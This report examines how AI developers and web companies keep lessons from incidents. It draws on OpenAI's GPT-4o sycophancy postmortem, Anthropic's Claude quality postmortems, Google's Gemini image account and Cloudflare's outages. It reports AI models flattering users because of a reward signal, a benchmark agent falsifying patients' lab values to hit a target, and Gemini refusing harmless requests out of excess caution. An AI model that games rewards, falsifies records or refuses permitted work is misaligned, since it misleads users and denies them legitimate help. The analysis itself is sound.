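# Postmortems and the persistence of institutional lessons at AI developers

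## What an institutional lesson is and where a company keeps it

When a model from a developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google fails, in public or in testing, the developer finds out what went wrong, why nobody caught it sooner, and what would stop it from happening again. An institutional lesson is knowledge from such a failure that still shapes what the organization does, whoever is working there. What an engineer learns from a bad launch is an institutional lesson only if launches still go differently after she leaves.

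### Incidents, postmortems and lessons

In this report, an incident is an event in which an AI system, or the process that builds and runs it, caused or nearly caused harm or behaved against its developer's stated intent. Official usage tends to be narrower. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) uses "AI incident" only for actual harm and calls a potential danger an "AI hazard". The harms that count, as listed on the blog beSpacific, range from injury and property damage to human rights breaches and disruption of critical infrastructure. The wider definition suits a study of learning better because accidents and near misses have similar sets of causes. Drupsteen, Groeneweg and Zwetsloot (2013) point out in *Critical Steps in Learning From Incidents* that which of the two occurs depends only on whether some defence is present.

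A postmortem is a written account of what happened in an incident, why it happened, why nobody caught it sooner, and what will change. *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of Google's handbook for the engineers who keep its services running, calls for one after any significant undesirable event and warns that without some formal way of learning, incidents "may recur ad infinitum". Corrective actions are the specific changes a company makes or promises after an incident. A recurrence is a later incident with substantially the same cause as one the company had already diagnosed.

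NATO's *Lessons Learned Handbook* (2022) distinguishes a "lesson identified" from a "lesson learned". A lesson identified is an observation with a diagnosed cause, a proposed remedy and an authority able to order it. It becomes a lesson learned only after someone has carried out the remedy and, where necessary, confirmed that it worked. By that standard, most postmortems contain lessons identified when they first appear.

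The word "learn" can mislead in a second way at AI companies, because their products learn too. A model learns when training changes the numbers inside it, while a company learns when it changes what its staff and tools do. Either can happen without the other. A model may stop inventing legal citations because of an unrelated change in its training data, in which case nobody knows why it stopped and nothing prevents the problem from returning. A company can also understand a fault thoroughly, write a rule against it, and still ship a model that has it.

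### How a developer makes a model, and why a fix may not carry over

A developer first creates a base model by gathering an enormous body of text and training a network to predict it. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), which describes how the company trained and tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the training data for these models included public web pages up to March 2025, data from third parties and paid contractors, data from users who had opted in, and material that Anthropic generated itself.

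Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process in fairly plain terms. OpenAI first trains the base model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model answers a prompt, reward signals score the answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Different signals can represent correctness, helpfulness, safety, whether users like the answer, or agreement with the model specification, the developer's published document on how its models should behave. The choice of signals and their weights shape the model's final behavior.

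Before release, the company runs its tests, has staff try the model by hand, and gives it to a small number of users for comparison. The company keeps changing the model after release. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the first year after launching it in ChatGPT, each with new post-training. The quickest way to change a model's behavior is to edit the system prompt, the instructions that the developer places before the user's messages, because this needs no retraining.

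When post-training fixes a fault, it changes the weights of one model. A new generation may start from a different base model without those changes, so the developer has to apply the fix again, with the same examples and reward signals, in training where much else is new. Someone can leave out some of the examples or signals. A new signal can also weaken an old one, as OpenAI believes happened when an April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter its users. The new base model's training data can also teach a fault that the old examples never addressed.

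Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic tested early snapshots, versions saved partway through training, by giving them system prompts that asked for harm. One typical prompt told the model it powered a medical advice app whose purpose was to sell sham products. The snapshots complied almost every time, far more often than previous Claude models had. While investigating, the company discovered that it had mistakenly left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. Anthropic doubts that this was the sole cause, and it needed several kinds of intervention to bring the finished model back to its predecessors' low rate. Still, the earlier models' restraint seems to have depended partly on someone including a particular dataset.

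The same model had also picked up a fictional scenario from its base data. Anthropic had published roughly 150,000 transcripts from an experiment built on the scenario, and these entered the training text without the instructions that explained the fiction. An early snapshot sometimes answered as though the fiction were true, even naming the invented chicken company. Anthropic trained against the habit with a purpose-made dataset, which removed most of it, and decided to put machine-readable markers in its published transcripts so that it can filter them out of future training data. It could also no longer rely on tests related to that experiment when it examined Opus 4.

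Outside comparisons of successive model generations give mixed results. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) placed models in 40 simulated workplaces where meeting a target tempts the agent to cheat. In one, the agent must invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but the database holds only 30 who qualify. One model rewrote the laboratory values of the other 25 patients. Between an older and a newer version, the rate of misconduct fell in five of nine model families and rose in four. Most of these changes are within sampling noise. The two that clearly exceed it are both increases, from 40.0% to 62.8% for xAI's Grok (version 4.1 to 4.20) and from 6.3% to 21.2% for OpenAI's GPT (5.1 to 5.5). In three other families, however, the severity of the misconduct fell by more than noise would explain.

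Other comparisons point other ways:

- In the coding-agent tests of *V³AST-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 stayed safe on 227 combinations of task and agent software where Opus 4.6 had failed, and the reverse happened on seven. The gap between two versions of Alibaba's Qwen was wider still, 310 against five.
- *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) covers eight releases in two phases. Attacks succeeded more often against the newer GPT and Claude models (up 8% and 10%, with Claude still the least harmful family) and less often against the newer Pixtral and Qwen models.
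- On the security of the code that models write, the researchers behind *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) found that the gap between working code and secure code widened in three families at a middle version and had narrowed again by the newest, at least when each model got fifty attempts. A comparison of the first and last versions alone would have missed it.

All of these studies measure behavior from outside, and none isolates a cause. GPT-5.1's low figure may have come from a deliberate fix that GPT-5.5 did not inherit, or it may have been unintended. The studies therefore cannot show how often a company loses a lesson, but they give reason not to assume that a model behaves well because the one before it did.

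### From incident to stored lesson

A lesson has to get through five steps:

1. Someone notices the problem.
2. Someone diagnoses the cause.
3. Someone with the authority to do so decides on a change.
4. The company stores the change in a place where it will have an effect later.
5. Someone comes back to check that the change is still there and that it works.

Safety specialists divide the sequence into more steps. Drupsteen and colleagues list eleven steps in four stages, and NATO lists six. ESReDA (2015), a European association for safety and reliability data, lists reporting, analysis and planning corrective actions in much the same order.

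A lesson can be lost at any of these stages, sometimes with the paperwork in order. In the NATO process, the responsible authority may "note" a lesson instead of approving it. The lesson then goes into an archive, and staff can retrieve it only with help from the people who run the database.

The last step, evaluation, seems to be the weakest. Drupsteen and colleagues surveyed Dutch safety professionals in seven sectors, including the chemical industry, construction and transport, and used 303 complete responses. Respondents named evaluation most often as the main bottleneck in their own organization (20%), followed by the reporting of incidents (19%). While 98% had a formal procedure for reporting, only 53% had one for evaluation. Respondents commented that evaluations often established only whether somebody had carried out the remedy, not whether it had prevented anything. Case studies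 at three companies found no example of anyone checking whether a remedy had worked.

The same survey has a striking figure for how much gets lost overall. The share of respondents who thought their organization performed a stage well was 65% for investigation, 60% for planning, 51% for intervention and 38% for evaluation. Drupsteen and colleagues multiply the four, since each stage depends on the one before:

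0.65 × 0.60 × 0.51 × 0.38 ≈ 0.076

By this estimate, organizations use under 10% of what they could learn. Multiplying the shares for the four stages assumes that the stages are statistically independent. If the organizations that investigate well also plan and evaluate well, as many as 38% could be doing all four properly. The inputs are also the opinions of people who often run the process themselves. The decline from stage to stage is better supported than the final figure.

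### Places of storage

An AI developer can store the change, the fourth step, in people, documents, or tests and reviews. OpenAI relies on hand-testers, whom it describes as experienced model designers who have absorbed its model specification. They judge how a model feels in use, which nobody has reduced to a score. Documents such as postmortems, launch checklists, and the model specification, or what Anthropic calls its constitution, record the reasoning. A developer can also turn a past failure into a regression evaluation, a test it runs on every later model or version to see whether the failure has returned. A release gate is a review or test that a model must pass before anyone uses or releases it.

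Automated controls, or guardrails, prevent or limit a failure without relying on anyone to remember the lesson. When Anthropic first tested Claude Opus 4 on a large set of clearly harmful requests, the model gave harmful answers to a few of the biological ones. Anthropic reran the biology prompts with its new safeguards, which are separate from the model's own behavior, and they blocked every harmful response.

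A company can also keep a lesson in its training data and reward signals, as examples and scores that someone must include each time it trains a model. Putting the same sort of instruction in the system prompt takes less work. Anthropic publishes most of the system prompts for its chat models, and *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (simonw, 2025) compares those for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 to warning signs, each of which suggests that somebody once did something very foolish.

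The last place is outside the company, in laws, technical standards and regulators' conditions. ESReDA treats the effect of accidents on regulations and standards as learning by society as a whole. These rules also apply to competitors that never had the incident. A lesson can be kept in several of these places at once, and some preserve it better than others. Software engineers have the longest experience with these differences.

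### Three tests of survival

Whether a lesson has survived a new model generation, a reorganization or a rushed launch is hard to judge from a company's own assurance. Three tests help:

1. The same cause has not produced a new incident.
2. The promised control still exists and is in force.
3. The control has changed a decision when that was costly.

A clean record is the easiest of these to claim, but it can be the result of luck. Suppose a company called Larkfield has a customer-service agent that issues refunds. When the payment system is slow to reply, the agent resends a request and the customer is refunded twice. Larkfield publishes a postmortem and promises to test every new model with a simulated slow reply. The test runs for four months, until the team moves to a new evaluation system and nobody transfers it. Two more models ship, no customer gets a double refund, and management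 considers the matter closed. Meanwhile, the payment provider happens to have started rejecting duplicate requests. Both new models still resend requests, so the double refunds return when Larkfield changes provider.

Larkfield had lost its lesson on the day of the move. Anyone who looked for the test would have found that out at once, but counting incidents could not show it. Even without a helpful provider, a short clean record is weak evidence that a lesson has survived. If a fault would return in 30% of releases with no control at all, there is still about a 34% chance (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) that three releases pass without it.

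Looking for the control takes more work and has to continue for years. In its guidance on managing lessons from emergencies, the UK government calls this "embedding", which includes monitoring both whether an organization made a change and whether it kept it. But a control can run on every model while managers approve whatever it flags. Whether they act on its results becomes clear only when doing so requires a sacrifice, such as delaying a launch by a month or leaving off a feature that users like. Outsiders seldom see these decisions, because a launch that a company quietly delays usually leaves no public trace.

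## What AI developers write in their incident postmortems

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, confirm their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act impulsively. When someone jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means seeking a person's approval at the expense of honest help. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two accounts of what went wrong. In the longer one, dated May 2, the company is unusually open about how it decides whether to release a model.

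### The GPT-4o sycophancy update

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. Staff watched early usage over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they edited the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday, April 28, they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

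The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so training on their clicks can make a model agree more. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, suspects that OpenAI trained a separate model to predict the clicks and that its score was too easy for GPT-4o to raise. OpenAI has not confirmed this. Lambert argues that when training offers several rewards, the model raises whichever is easiest to raise.

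Before OpenAI released the update, its offline evaluations, which are tests on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. So did the A/B test, which compared versions of the model among a small number of users. Some expert testers reported that the model felt "slightly" off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. No deployment test measured sycophancy. The company's model specification discouraged the behavior, staff had discussed the risk for a while, and researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but OpenAI had not built any of this knowledge into a check that could block a release.

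OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the numbers. It launched the update because users in the A/B test liked the model, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B result was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI's A/B tests use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among their measures, and the update had trained the model on the same kind of rating. Training on these ratings tends to improve a model's results on tests that count them.

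The postmortem contains these promises:

- OpenAI will treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when it has only rough measurements or testers' impressions to go on and the A/B numbers look good.
- It will add sycophancy evaluations to the deployment process.
- In some cases, it will let volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase before launch.
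- It will give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision.
- It will improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests.
- It will test more thoroughly whether models follow the model specification.
- It will announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The promise about blocking launches is the strongest because it commits OpenAI to the opposite decision if the same situation arises, although only later launches can show whether the company kept it. The promise about sycophancy evaluations is also specific. The promises to give "more weight" and to "improve" are so vague that OpenAI could hardly break them.

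A bigger gap is that no promise concerns reward signals. OpenAI's diagnosis is that a new signal upset the balance among the old ones, but nothing on the list requires anyone to check a new signal for side effects before training with it. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's shorter account of April 29, had at least mentioned changing how the company uses feedback so as to favor long-term satisfaction. It attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback and left out the testers' doubts, the missing evaluation and the decision to overrule the testers.

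Reporters later added facts that neither account contains. For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The company had made many candidate versions and chose one known internally as HH, partly because users were more likely to come back to it daily. The Model Behavior team, which handles ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and to praise, and according to three employees it opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. This is in tension with OpenAI's description of testers who felt something was slightly off. Both could be true if the formal testing instructions omitted sycophancy while the team was discussing it elsewhere, but OpenAI's account describes the warning more vaguely than the employees remember it.

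Their reporting also gives a different account of the rollback. OpenAI restored a version from late March, known as GG, and told users that it was more balanced. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had written publicly that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, which included GG. According to the reporters, the company did not want to lose GG's gains in math, science and coding by restoring an older version. In August 2025 it replaced the default model with GPT-5, which was less validating. Much of the detail comes from employees who spoke anonymously, but Altman's post is public. Someone who read only the postmortem would have thought the problem was over by the end of April.

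### Two accounts from Anthropic

Anthropic has published two postmortems about worse answers from Claude, seven months apart, so it is possible to ask whether the promises in one helped in the next. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) covers August and early September 2025. The faults were in the systems that run the models, not in the models' training.

The first bug, which began on August 5, sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. On August 29, a routine change in how the company spread traffic across servers made the problem much worse, and in the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted in this period. The second bug, a misconfiguration on August 25, made Claude occasionally insert Thai or Chinese characters into English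 answers. Anthropic doesn't report what share of requests the second or third bug affected.

The remaining bug is the most relevant to how lessons persist. When Claude writes, the software calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of one) and picks among the more likely ones. In December 2024, Anthropic found that on Google's TPU chips the system sometimes dropped the most likely token when it was set to always choose that token. Engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they traced the fault to steps of the calculation that ran at different numerical precision, rewrote the code, and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the root cause. Removing it exposed a different fault in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens quickly, which sometimes returned completely wrong results.

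Anthropic lost a protection because its engineers had understood most, but not all, of the earlier problem. They knew why they had added the workaround but not everything it did. A permanent test for the symptom, the missing token, might have caught the mistake, but the bug came and went with unrelated conditions, so a simple test could have missed it.

Users had complained since early August, but Anthropic could not tell their reports from the usual variation in feedback and did not open an investigation until late August. Its evaluations missed the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The routing fix came 30 days after the bug began, and fixes for the other two bugs took between 8 and 18 days, depending on the model. Anthropic added a test for stray characters to its deployment process. It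 also promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems, to build faster tools for investigating users' reports without weakening their privacy, and to develop more sensitive evaluations, some of which it had already built.

Complaints about Claude Code were mounting again by the following March. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reported on them in Fortune on April 14, nine days before Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* appeared. The company again found three causes, this time in the product built around the models:

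- On March 4 it lowered the default "effort", which governs how long the model thinks, from high to medium, because long waits made the program look frozen. It reversed this on April 7.
- On March 26 it shipped a change that was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned after an hour away. A bug cleared it on every turn for the rest of the session, so Claude kept working while forgetting why it had done things. Anthropic fixed this on April 10.
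- On April 16 it added a system prompt instruction that limited the length of answers. Weeks of testing had shown no harm. A broader set of evaluations then included one with a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

Anthropic named the affected models but did not give the share of requests or users affected. The memory bug had passed human and automated code review and several layers of tests, and two unrelated experiments hid it from staff who tried to reproduce it.

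It is hard to tell from outside whether the September promises helped. Anthropic writes that it could immediately confirm that the API, which gives developers direct access to the models, was unaffected. Continuous evaluations of the live systems would make that possible, but Anthropic does not say how it knew, and the April account never mentions the September promises. The September and April accounts describe the early weeks in nearly the same way. Complaints looked like normal variation at first, the evaluations did not show what users were experiencing, and detailed user reports contributed much to finding the faults. Repairs came 34, 15 and 4 days after the respective changes. The 34-day delay arose more because Anthropic was slow to agree that the change was a problem than because it was slow to detect it, since it had lowered the effort setting on purpose and told users about it in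 the program.

The most likely interpretation is that Anthropic fixed the layer that had broken and left the same weakness in the layer above it. September's lesson could have been that Anthropic's evaluations miss declines that users notice, wherever the decline starts, but the corrective actions dealt mostly with the servers. This is only one pair of incidents, though, and nobody outside Anthropic knows how many server faults the new evaluations caught before users could see them.

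Anthropic's promises of April 2026 are more concrete. It will run a broad set of evaluations for every system prompt change to Claude Code, have more staff use the public version, and give any change that might reduce intelligence a trial period and a gradual rollout. It is also giving its automated code reviewer access to more of the surrounding code. In a retrospective test with that access, Claude Opus 4.7 found the memory bug, but Opus 4.6 did not.

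Both accounts also include assurances about quality. In September 2025 Anthropic wrote that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load, and in April 2026 that it never intentionally degrades its models. According to Infobae's *Claude no sabotea el trabajo* (2026), when the company launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it put limits on some questions about language-model research that could alter Claude's answers without the user knowing. The limits were meant to keep competitors from using the model to build rivals. Anthropic withdrew them after two days and said that hiding them had been a mistake. Whether they broke the April assurance depends on whether "degrade" covers a deliberate restriction on a use that the terms of service already banned. Such a broad assurance is of little help to a user who wants to know why an answer has got worse.

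### Two shorter accounts and a comparison

Google published an early example from the chatbot era in February 2024. Three weeks after its Gemini app began generating pictures of people, the company switched the feature off because some images were inaccurate or offensive. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), Raghavan, a senior vice president, gave two causes. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had failed to exclude cases, such as particular historical settings, where a range was wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than intended and refused harmless requests. Raghavan promised "extensive testing" before the feature returned but did not explain why earlier testing had missed the problem.

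OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models, from GPT-5.1 onward, mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. The company traced the habit to a reward signal for "Nerdy", a personality that ChatGPT users could choose. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the signal tended to score answers containing those words higher than answers to the same problem without them. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of their goblin mentions, and the habit then spread to answers outside that personality. GPT-5.5 had already started training when OpenAI found the cause, so the company instructed it to avoid the subject in Codex, its coding tool. This was a second unintended effect of a reward signal, less than a year after the promises, which had not covered reward signals.

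| | Google, Feb. 2024 (Raghavan) | OpenAI, May 2025 | Anthropic, Sept. 2025 | Anthropic, April 2026 | OpenAI, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Tuning for variety applied too widely; excess caution | New reward signal and other changes weakened the main signal | Three infrastructure bugs | Lower default effort; memory bug; limit on answer length | Reward signal favored creature words |
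| Why missed | Not stated | No sycophancy test; numbers outweighed testers | Insensitive evaluations; confusing symptoms; privacy limits | Evaluations and staff use did not reproduce the faults | Slow rise that no test flagged |
| Who decided | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Corrective actions | Feature off until improved and tested | Behavior can block launches; sycophancy tests; fuller release notes | Better evaluations, also on live systems; faster debugging | Tests for every prompt change; gradual rollouts | Signal removed; training data filtered; new audit tools |
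| Owner | None | None | None | None | None |
| Deadline | None | None | None | None | None; main fixes already made |
| Later public check | None promised | None promised | None promised | None promised | None promised |

All five accounts explain the cause, and most explain why the company missed it. None names the person or team that approved the change, assigns an owner to any corrective action, or gives a deadline for unfinished ones. Raghavan signed his account, and Anthropic credits a writer for its 2025 postmortem, but signing or writing an account does not make someone responsible for the testing. The companies may well record owners and dates in internal versions, but outsiders cannot tell whether they do.

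OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each launch, but outsiders cannot tell from a model's behavior alone whether it has done so. If a later model does not flatter its users, that may again be luck. If it does, OpenAI may have dropped the test, run a poor one, or run a good one and launched anyway. Publishing a result for each release would rule out most of these possibilities. A deadline would let outsiders count a missing result as a failure after that date, and a named owner would give journalists and regulators someone to ask. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), written by former technology officials of three US agencies, describes the same problem three months after the rollback. OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification, and the officials could not establish who had authorized the release.

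A few promises are easier to check. Anyone can read OpenAI's release notes to see whether they list known limitations. On September 12, Anthropic announced in *Model output quality* (2025), an entry on its public status page, that it would publish a technical postmortem the following week, and it did so on September 17. None of the longer-term promises in that postmortem has a date or a result the public can see.

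### Whether a thin account is worth publishing

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, called OpenAI's April 29 account "relatively thin" but found it notable that the company had published one at all. Three days later, OpenAI published a fuller account, which reminded him of a good outage postmortem. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the criticism led to the second account, but the first did give people something specific to criticize.

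Even an incomplete account gives later readers a baseline. Readers could ask whether Anthropic's September list helped in April only because Anthropic had published it. OpenAI's admission that it had no sycophancy test gives other developers a reason to check for the same gap, and Lambert expected people to cite the postmortem as one of the best summaries of how a leading developer decides on a release. He adds that OpenAI's model specification helped, because the company had already used it to say publicly that it did not want sycophantic models. He thinks people would have been more forgiving of Gemini's images if Google had had a similar document that asked for historical accuracy.

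Critics object that the company chooses which facts to include. OpenAI left out the Slack channel and the flaws of the version it restored, and these became public only because a newspaper with dozens of sources inside the company reported them. A plausible account can also end public interest before anyone has carried out the remedy. In July 2025, Georgetown's officials were still asking how OpenAI had tested its fixes and whether it had told affected users what kind of answers they had received.

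AI developers also tend to publish postmortems after public embarrassment. In all five cases, the public had noticed the fault before the company explained it. OpenAI explained the goblins after users had found the instruction against them in Codex, as Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reported. Anthropic's second postmortem followed six weeks of complaints about Claude Code's quality, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). A fault that only staff can see, such as a skipped safety test, puts no public pressure on the company to explain it, so published postmortems probably overrepresent flattery, odd words and slow coding agents.

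## How software engineering builds lessons into tests, automation and guardrails

After many outages, companies that run large online services have developed a routine. Staff write a postmortem that blames nobody and turn its findings into action items, the industry's name for corrective actions. They add a test for the fault and, where they can, change the software so that nobody has to remember the lesson. *Postmortem Action Items* (Lunney, Lueder and Beyer, 2017), an article about practice at Google, calls leaving an action item without an owner the surest way to leave the work unfinished. None of the five accounts from AI developers named an owner for a corrective action.

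### Postmortems without blame

John Allspaw, then at the online marketplace Etsy, argued for blamelessness in a 2012 essay that he later reposted on his blog, Kitchen Soap (2013). In his view, engineers whose actions contributed to an outage must be able to say what they did, saw and assumed without fear of punishment. If they are afraid, they leave things out, so managers know less about how people really do the work, and the conditions behind the outage remain for the next engineer. Allspaw thinks this approach still holds engineers accountable, because the person who made the error knows most about it and should help devise the remedy.

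In practice, facilitators keep asking why the action made sense at the time. Etsy's (2016) guide to doing this includes a story adapted from real meeting notes. An engineer had caused a nine-minute outage and said he hadn't been paying attention. The facilitator asked him to go through his steps again, and he put the page of test results on the big screen. It showed eight failed tests. Most people in the room, including the facilitator, had read the 8 as a zero, because the small italic font put slashes through its zeros. If the meeting had stopped at "engineer error", its lesson would have been to be more careful. Instead, the team that owned the page decided to change the font.

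Allspaw and Google disagree about the purpose of a postmortem meeting. Allspaw argues in Etsy's guide that learning comes before fixing, because teams that rush to fixes tend to keep the explanation they arrived with. Google, in a workbook for its reliability engineers, calls a postmortem without action items ineffective. I find Google's position stronger when a lesson has to last after the people at the meeting have left, because they take what they learned with them. But a fix that nobody fully understands is fragile too, like the workaround for missing tokens that Anthropic's engineers removed too soon.

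### Action items, owners and dates

In the thousands of Google postmortems that Lunney and colleagues draw on, the most common shortcoming was lack of follow-up. To counter this, Google's rules say that the postmortem for any outage visible to users must contain at least one action item of the two highest priorities, P0 and P1, which mark a high or medium risk that the incident will recur if the work isn't done. Every item needs an owner, even if that person's first task is to find someone better placed. Each item should start with a verb, be narrow in scope and make clear when the work is finished. An instruction to add an alert for every case in which the service returns more than 1% errors meets this standard, while "Investigate monitoring for this scenario" does not.

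Google's workbook also singles out "improve", the word OpenAI used about its offline evaluations, because nobody can measure whether such work has succeeded.

Google also tracks how long items stay open, and on average its engineers close high-priority items faster than low-priority ones. But among unfinished items, P1 items have been open almost as long as P3 items, which carry only a trivial risk if neglected. Lunney and colleagues do not explain this. Perhaps engineers heed priority labels only in the first weeks, while they remember the outage, and later put newer work first. Or the remaining items may be the hard ones, whatever their label. These are one company's observations of its own process, and they cover how long items stay open, not how many are never finished.

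Google warns that if managers reward engineers for writing postmortems but not for closing the action items, unfinished postmortems will pile up. Twice a year it holds "FixIt" weeks and gives small prizes to the engineers who close the most action items. When a team keeps having similar incidents, Google's workbook suggests asking whether new features are taking precedence over repairs.

Google is confident that its investment in postmortems has led to fewer outages. It gives no figures for this, and there is no similar company without postmortems to compare it with.

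### Why some fixes last longer than others

One outage in the workbook shows the choices engineers have after an incident. Google keeps racks of machines, which it calls satellites, in other companies' buildings to serve nearby users. An automated process for retiring one rack had erased its disks but failed partway, so engineers ran it again. On the second run, the list of machines to retire was empty. The software treated the empty list as "no filter" and within minutes erased the disks of every satellite machine worldwide. Google's main data centers took over the traffic, so users noticed little more than slightly slower service, but reinstalling the machines took two days.

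Engineers usually record such a fault with a regression test, the ordinary software counterpart of the regression evaluation. An engineer writes a small program that recreates the situation, here by retiring the same rack twice on a test system, and checks that the second run selects no machines. She first runs the test on the faulty code, where it has to fail, because a test that passes there does not detect the fault. Then she runs it on the corrected code, where it has to pass. From then on, the test runs automatically whenever anyone changes the software.

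A test is only one of the possible fixes. They can be ranked by how much they still need from people years later:

| Kind of fix | Applied to the satellite outage | What it needs from people later |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Tell engineers to look at the list before a second run | Everyone remembers, including people who join later |
| Document | Describe the danger in the operating manual | Someone keeps the manual current, and others open it at the right moment |
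| Checklist | Require a count of the selected machines before erasing | Someone does the step properly every time |
| Automated test | Retire a rack twice on a test system on every software change | Someone keeps the test running and acts on a failure |
| Design | Make the software reject an empty list and limit what one operation can reach | Nobody removes the protection |

Google's workbook supports the general direction of this ranking where it describes changing people's behavior as less reliable than changing automated systems. Google's own remedies for the satellites were mostly near the bottom of the table. Engineers spent several weeks adding checks to the automation and making it safe to run twice. One of the workbook's examples of a good action item is a ban on any single operation that affects servers across certain boundaries.

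Fixes near the top decay because people leave, their replacements never hear the advice, and the manual isn't updated when the system changes. A checklist lasts longer, but the check almost always finds nothing, so skipping it on a busy day seems harmless. If engineers do a manual check properly 99% of the time, the chance that they never miss it over 100 operations is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

The weakness of automated fixes is that they cover only the failures somebody foresaw. Three years after the satellite outage, Google had a similar incident in which a number of satellites stopped serving traffic. The company credits the action items from the first outage with making the second far smaller. Lunney et al. quote a colleague's remark that incidents rarely repeat but sometimes "rhyme", and advise against alerts so specific that they would catch only an exact repeat.

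For faults that nobody foresaw, engineers rely on staged rollout, releasing a change to a small share of servers or users first and widening it in steps. Software monitors the error rate at each step and restores the previous version if the rate passes a limit, which is called automatic rollback. A related control, the configuration check, tests a new settings file for size and format before a program uses it and keeps the last good one if the new file fails. Cloudflare had staged rollout for one kind of change but not another, and in late 2025 that difference led to two large outages within 17 days.

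### Cloudflare's outages of November and December 2025

Cloudflare runs servers that stand between websites and their visitors. Roughly 20% of web traffic passes through them, according to Tech Times' *Cloudflare Outage* (2026). *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025), the chief executive's account of the first outage, is far more detailed than any of the AI developers' postmortems.

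At 11:05 UTC that day, Cloudflare changed the permissions on a database. A query then began to return duplicate rows, because its author had assumed it would cover only one set of tables. The query produced a file listing the traits Cloudflare uses to tell bots from people. The list normally had about 60 entries, and the software on Cloudflare's servers allowed for 200. The new file exceeded that limit, and when Cloudflare sent it to its whole network, the newest version of the software crashed on reading it. For a while only some of the files were bad, so the network kept failing and recovering, and engineers suspected an attack. By 14:30 most traffic was flowing again.

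Prince listed four follow-up steps:

- Cloudflare would check its own configuration files as strictly as it checks users' input.
- It would add more global kill switches for features.
- It would stop error reports from overwhelming its systems.
- It would review how every module of the core software behaves when something goes wrong.

The list did not include staged rollout of configuration. Prince instead explained that the file had to reach the whole network quickly because attackers change tactics quickly.

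On December 5, Cloudflare began raising the amount of each request that its firewall could inspect, to protect customers against a newly disclosed flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. It rolled this change out gradually. Engineers noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the larger size. The tool wasn't needed at the time and didn't affect customers' traffic, so they turned it off through the global configuration system, which reaches every server within seconds. In the older version of Cloudflare's software, this exposed a bug that had been there for years. For about 25 minutes, the bug affected customers who accounted for about 28% of the HTTP traffic that Cloudflare carries.

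Cloudflare (2025) admitted the connection on the same day. It wrote that after November it had told hundreds of customers about planned changes to stop a single update from causing widespread damage. It believed these would have helped, but it had not finished deploying them. The reports of an unfinished safeguard are therefore correct, but the safeguard was not among the four steps Prince had published, so someone who followed up only those steps would not have known to ask about it.

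Two of the four steps are relevant to what happened in December. The engineers followed a well-defined written procedure exactly when they turned the tool off with a kill switch, but nobody had ever used the switch on that type of rule, and the procedure did not cover it. A completed review of the core software's failure modes might have found the bug.

Cloudflare's December outage was a recurrence of November's in how the change was deployed, but not in the underlying bug. Cloudflare called the November change unrelated, and the two bugs do have little in common. Gergely's newsletter article, *Cloudflare’s latest outage proves dangers of global configuration changes (again)*, said the same thing had happened again, and by December 19 Cloudflare largely agreed. Its repair plan, *Code Orange* (2025), identified instant global deployment of configuration as the main thing the outages shared.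 Deployment was also where a general remedy was possible.

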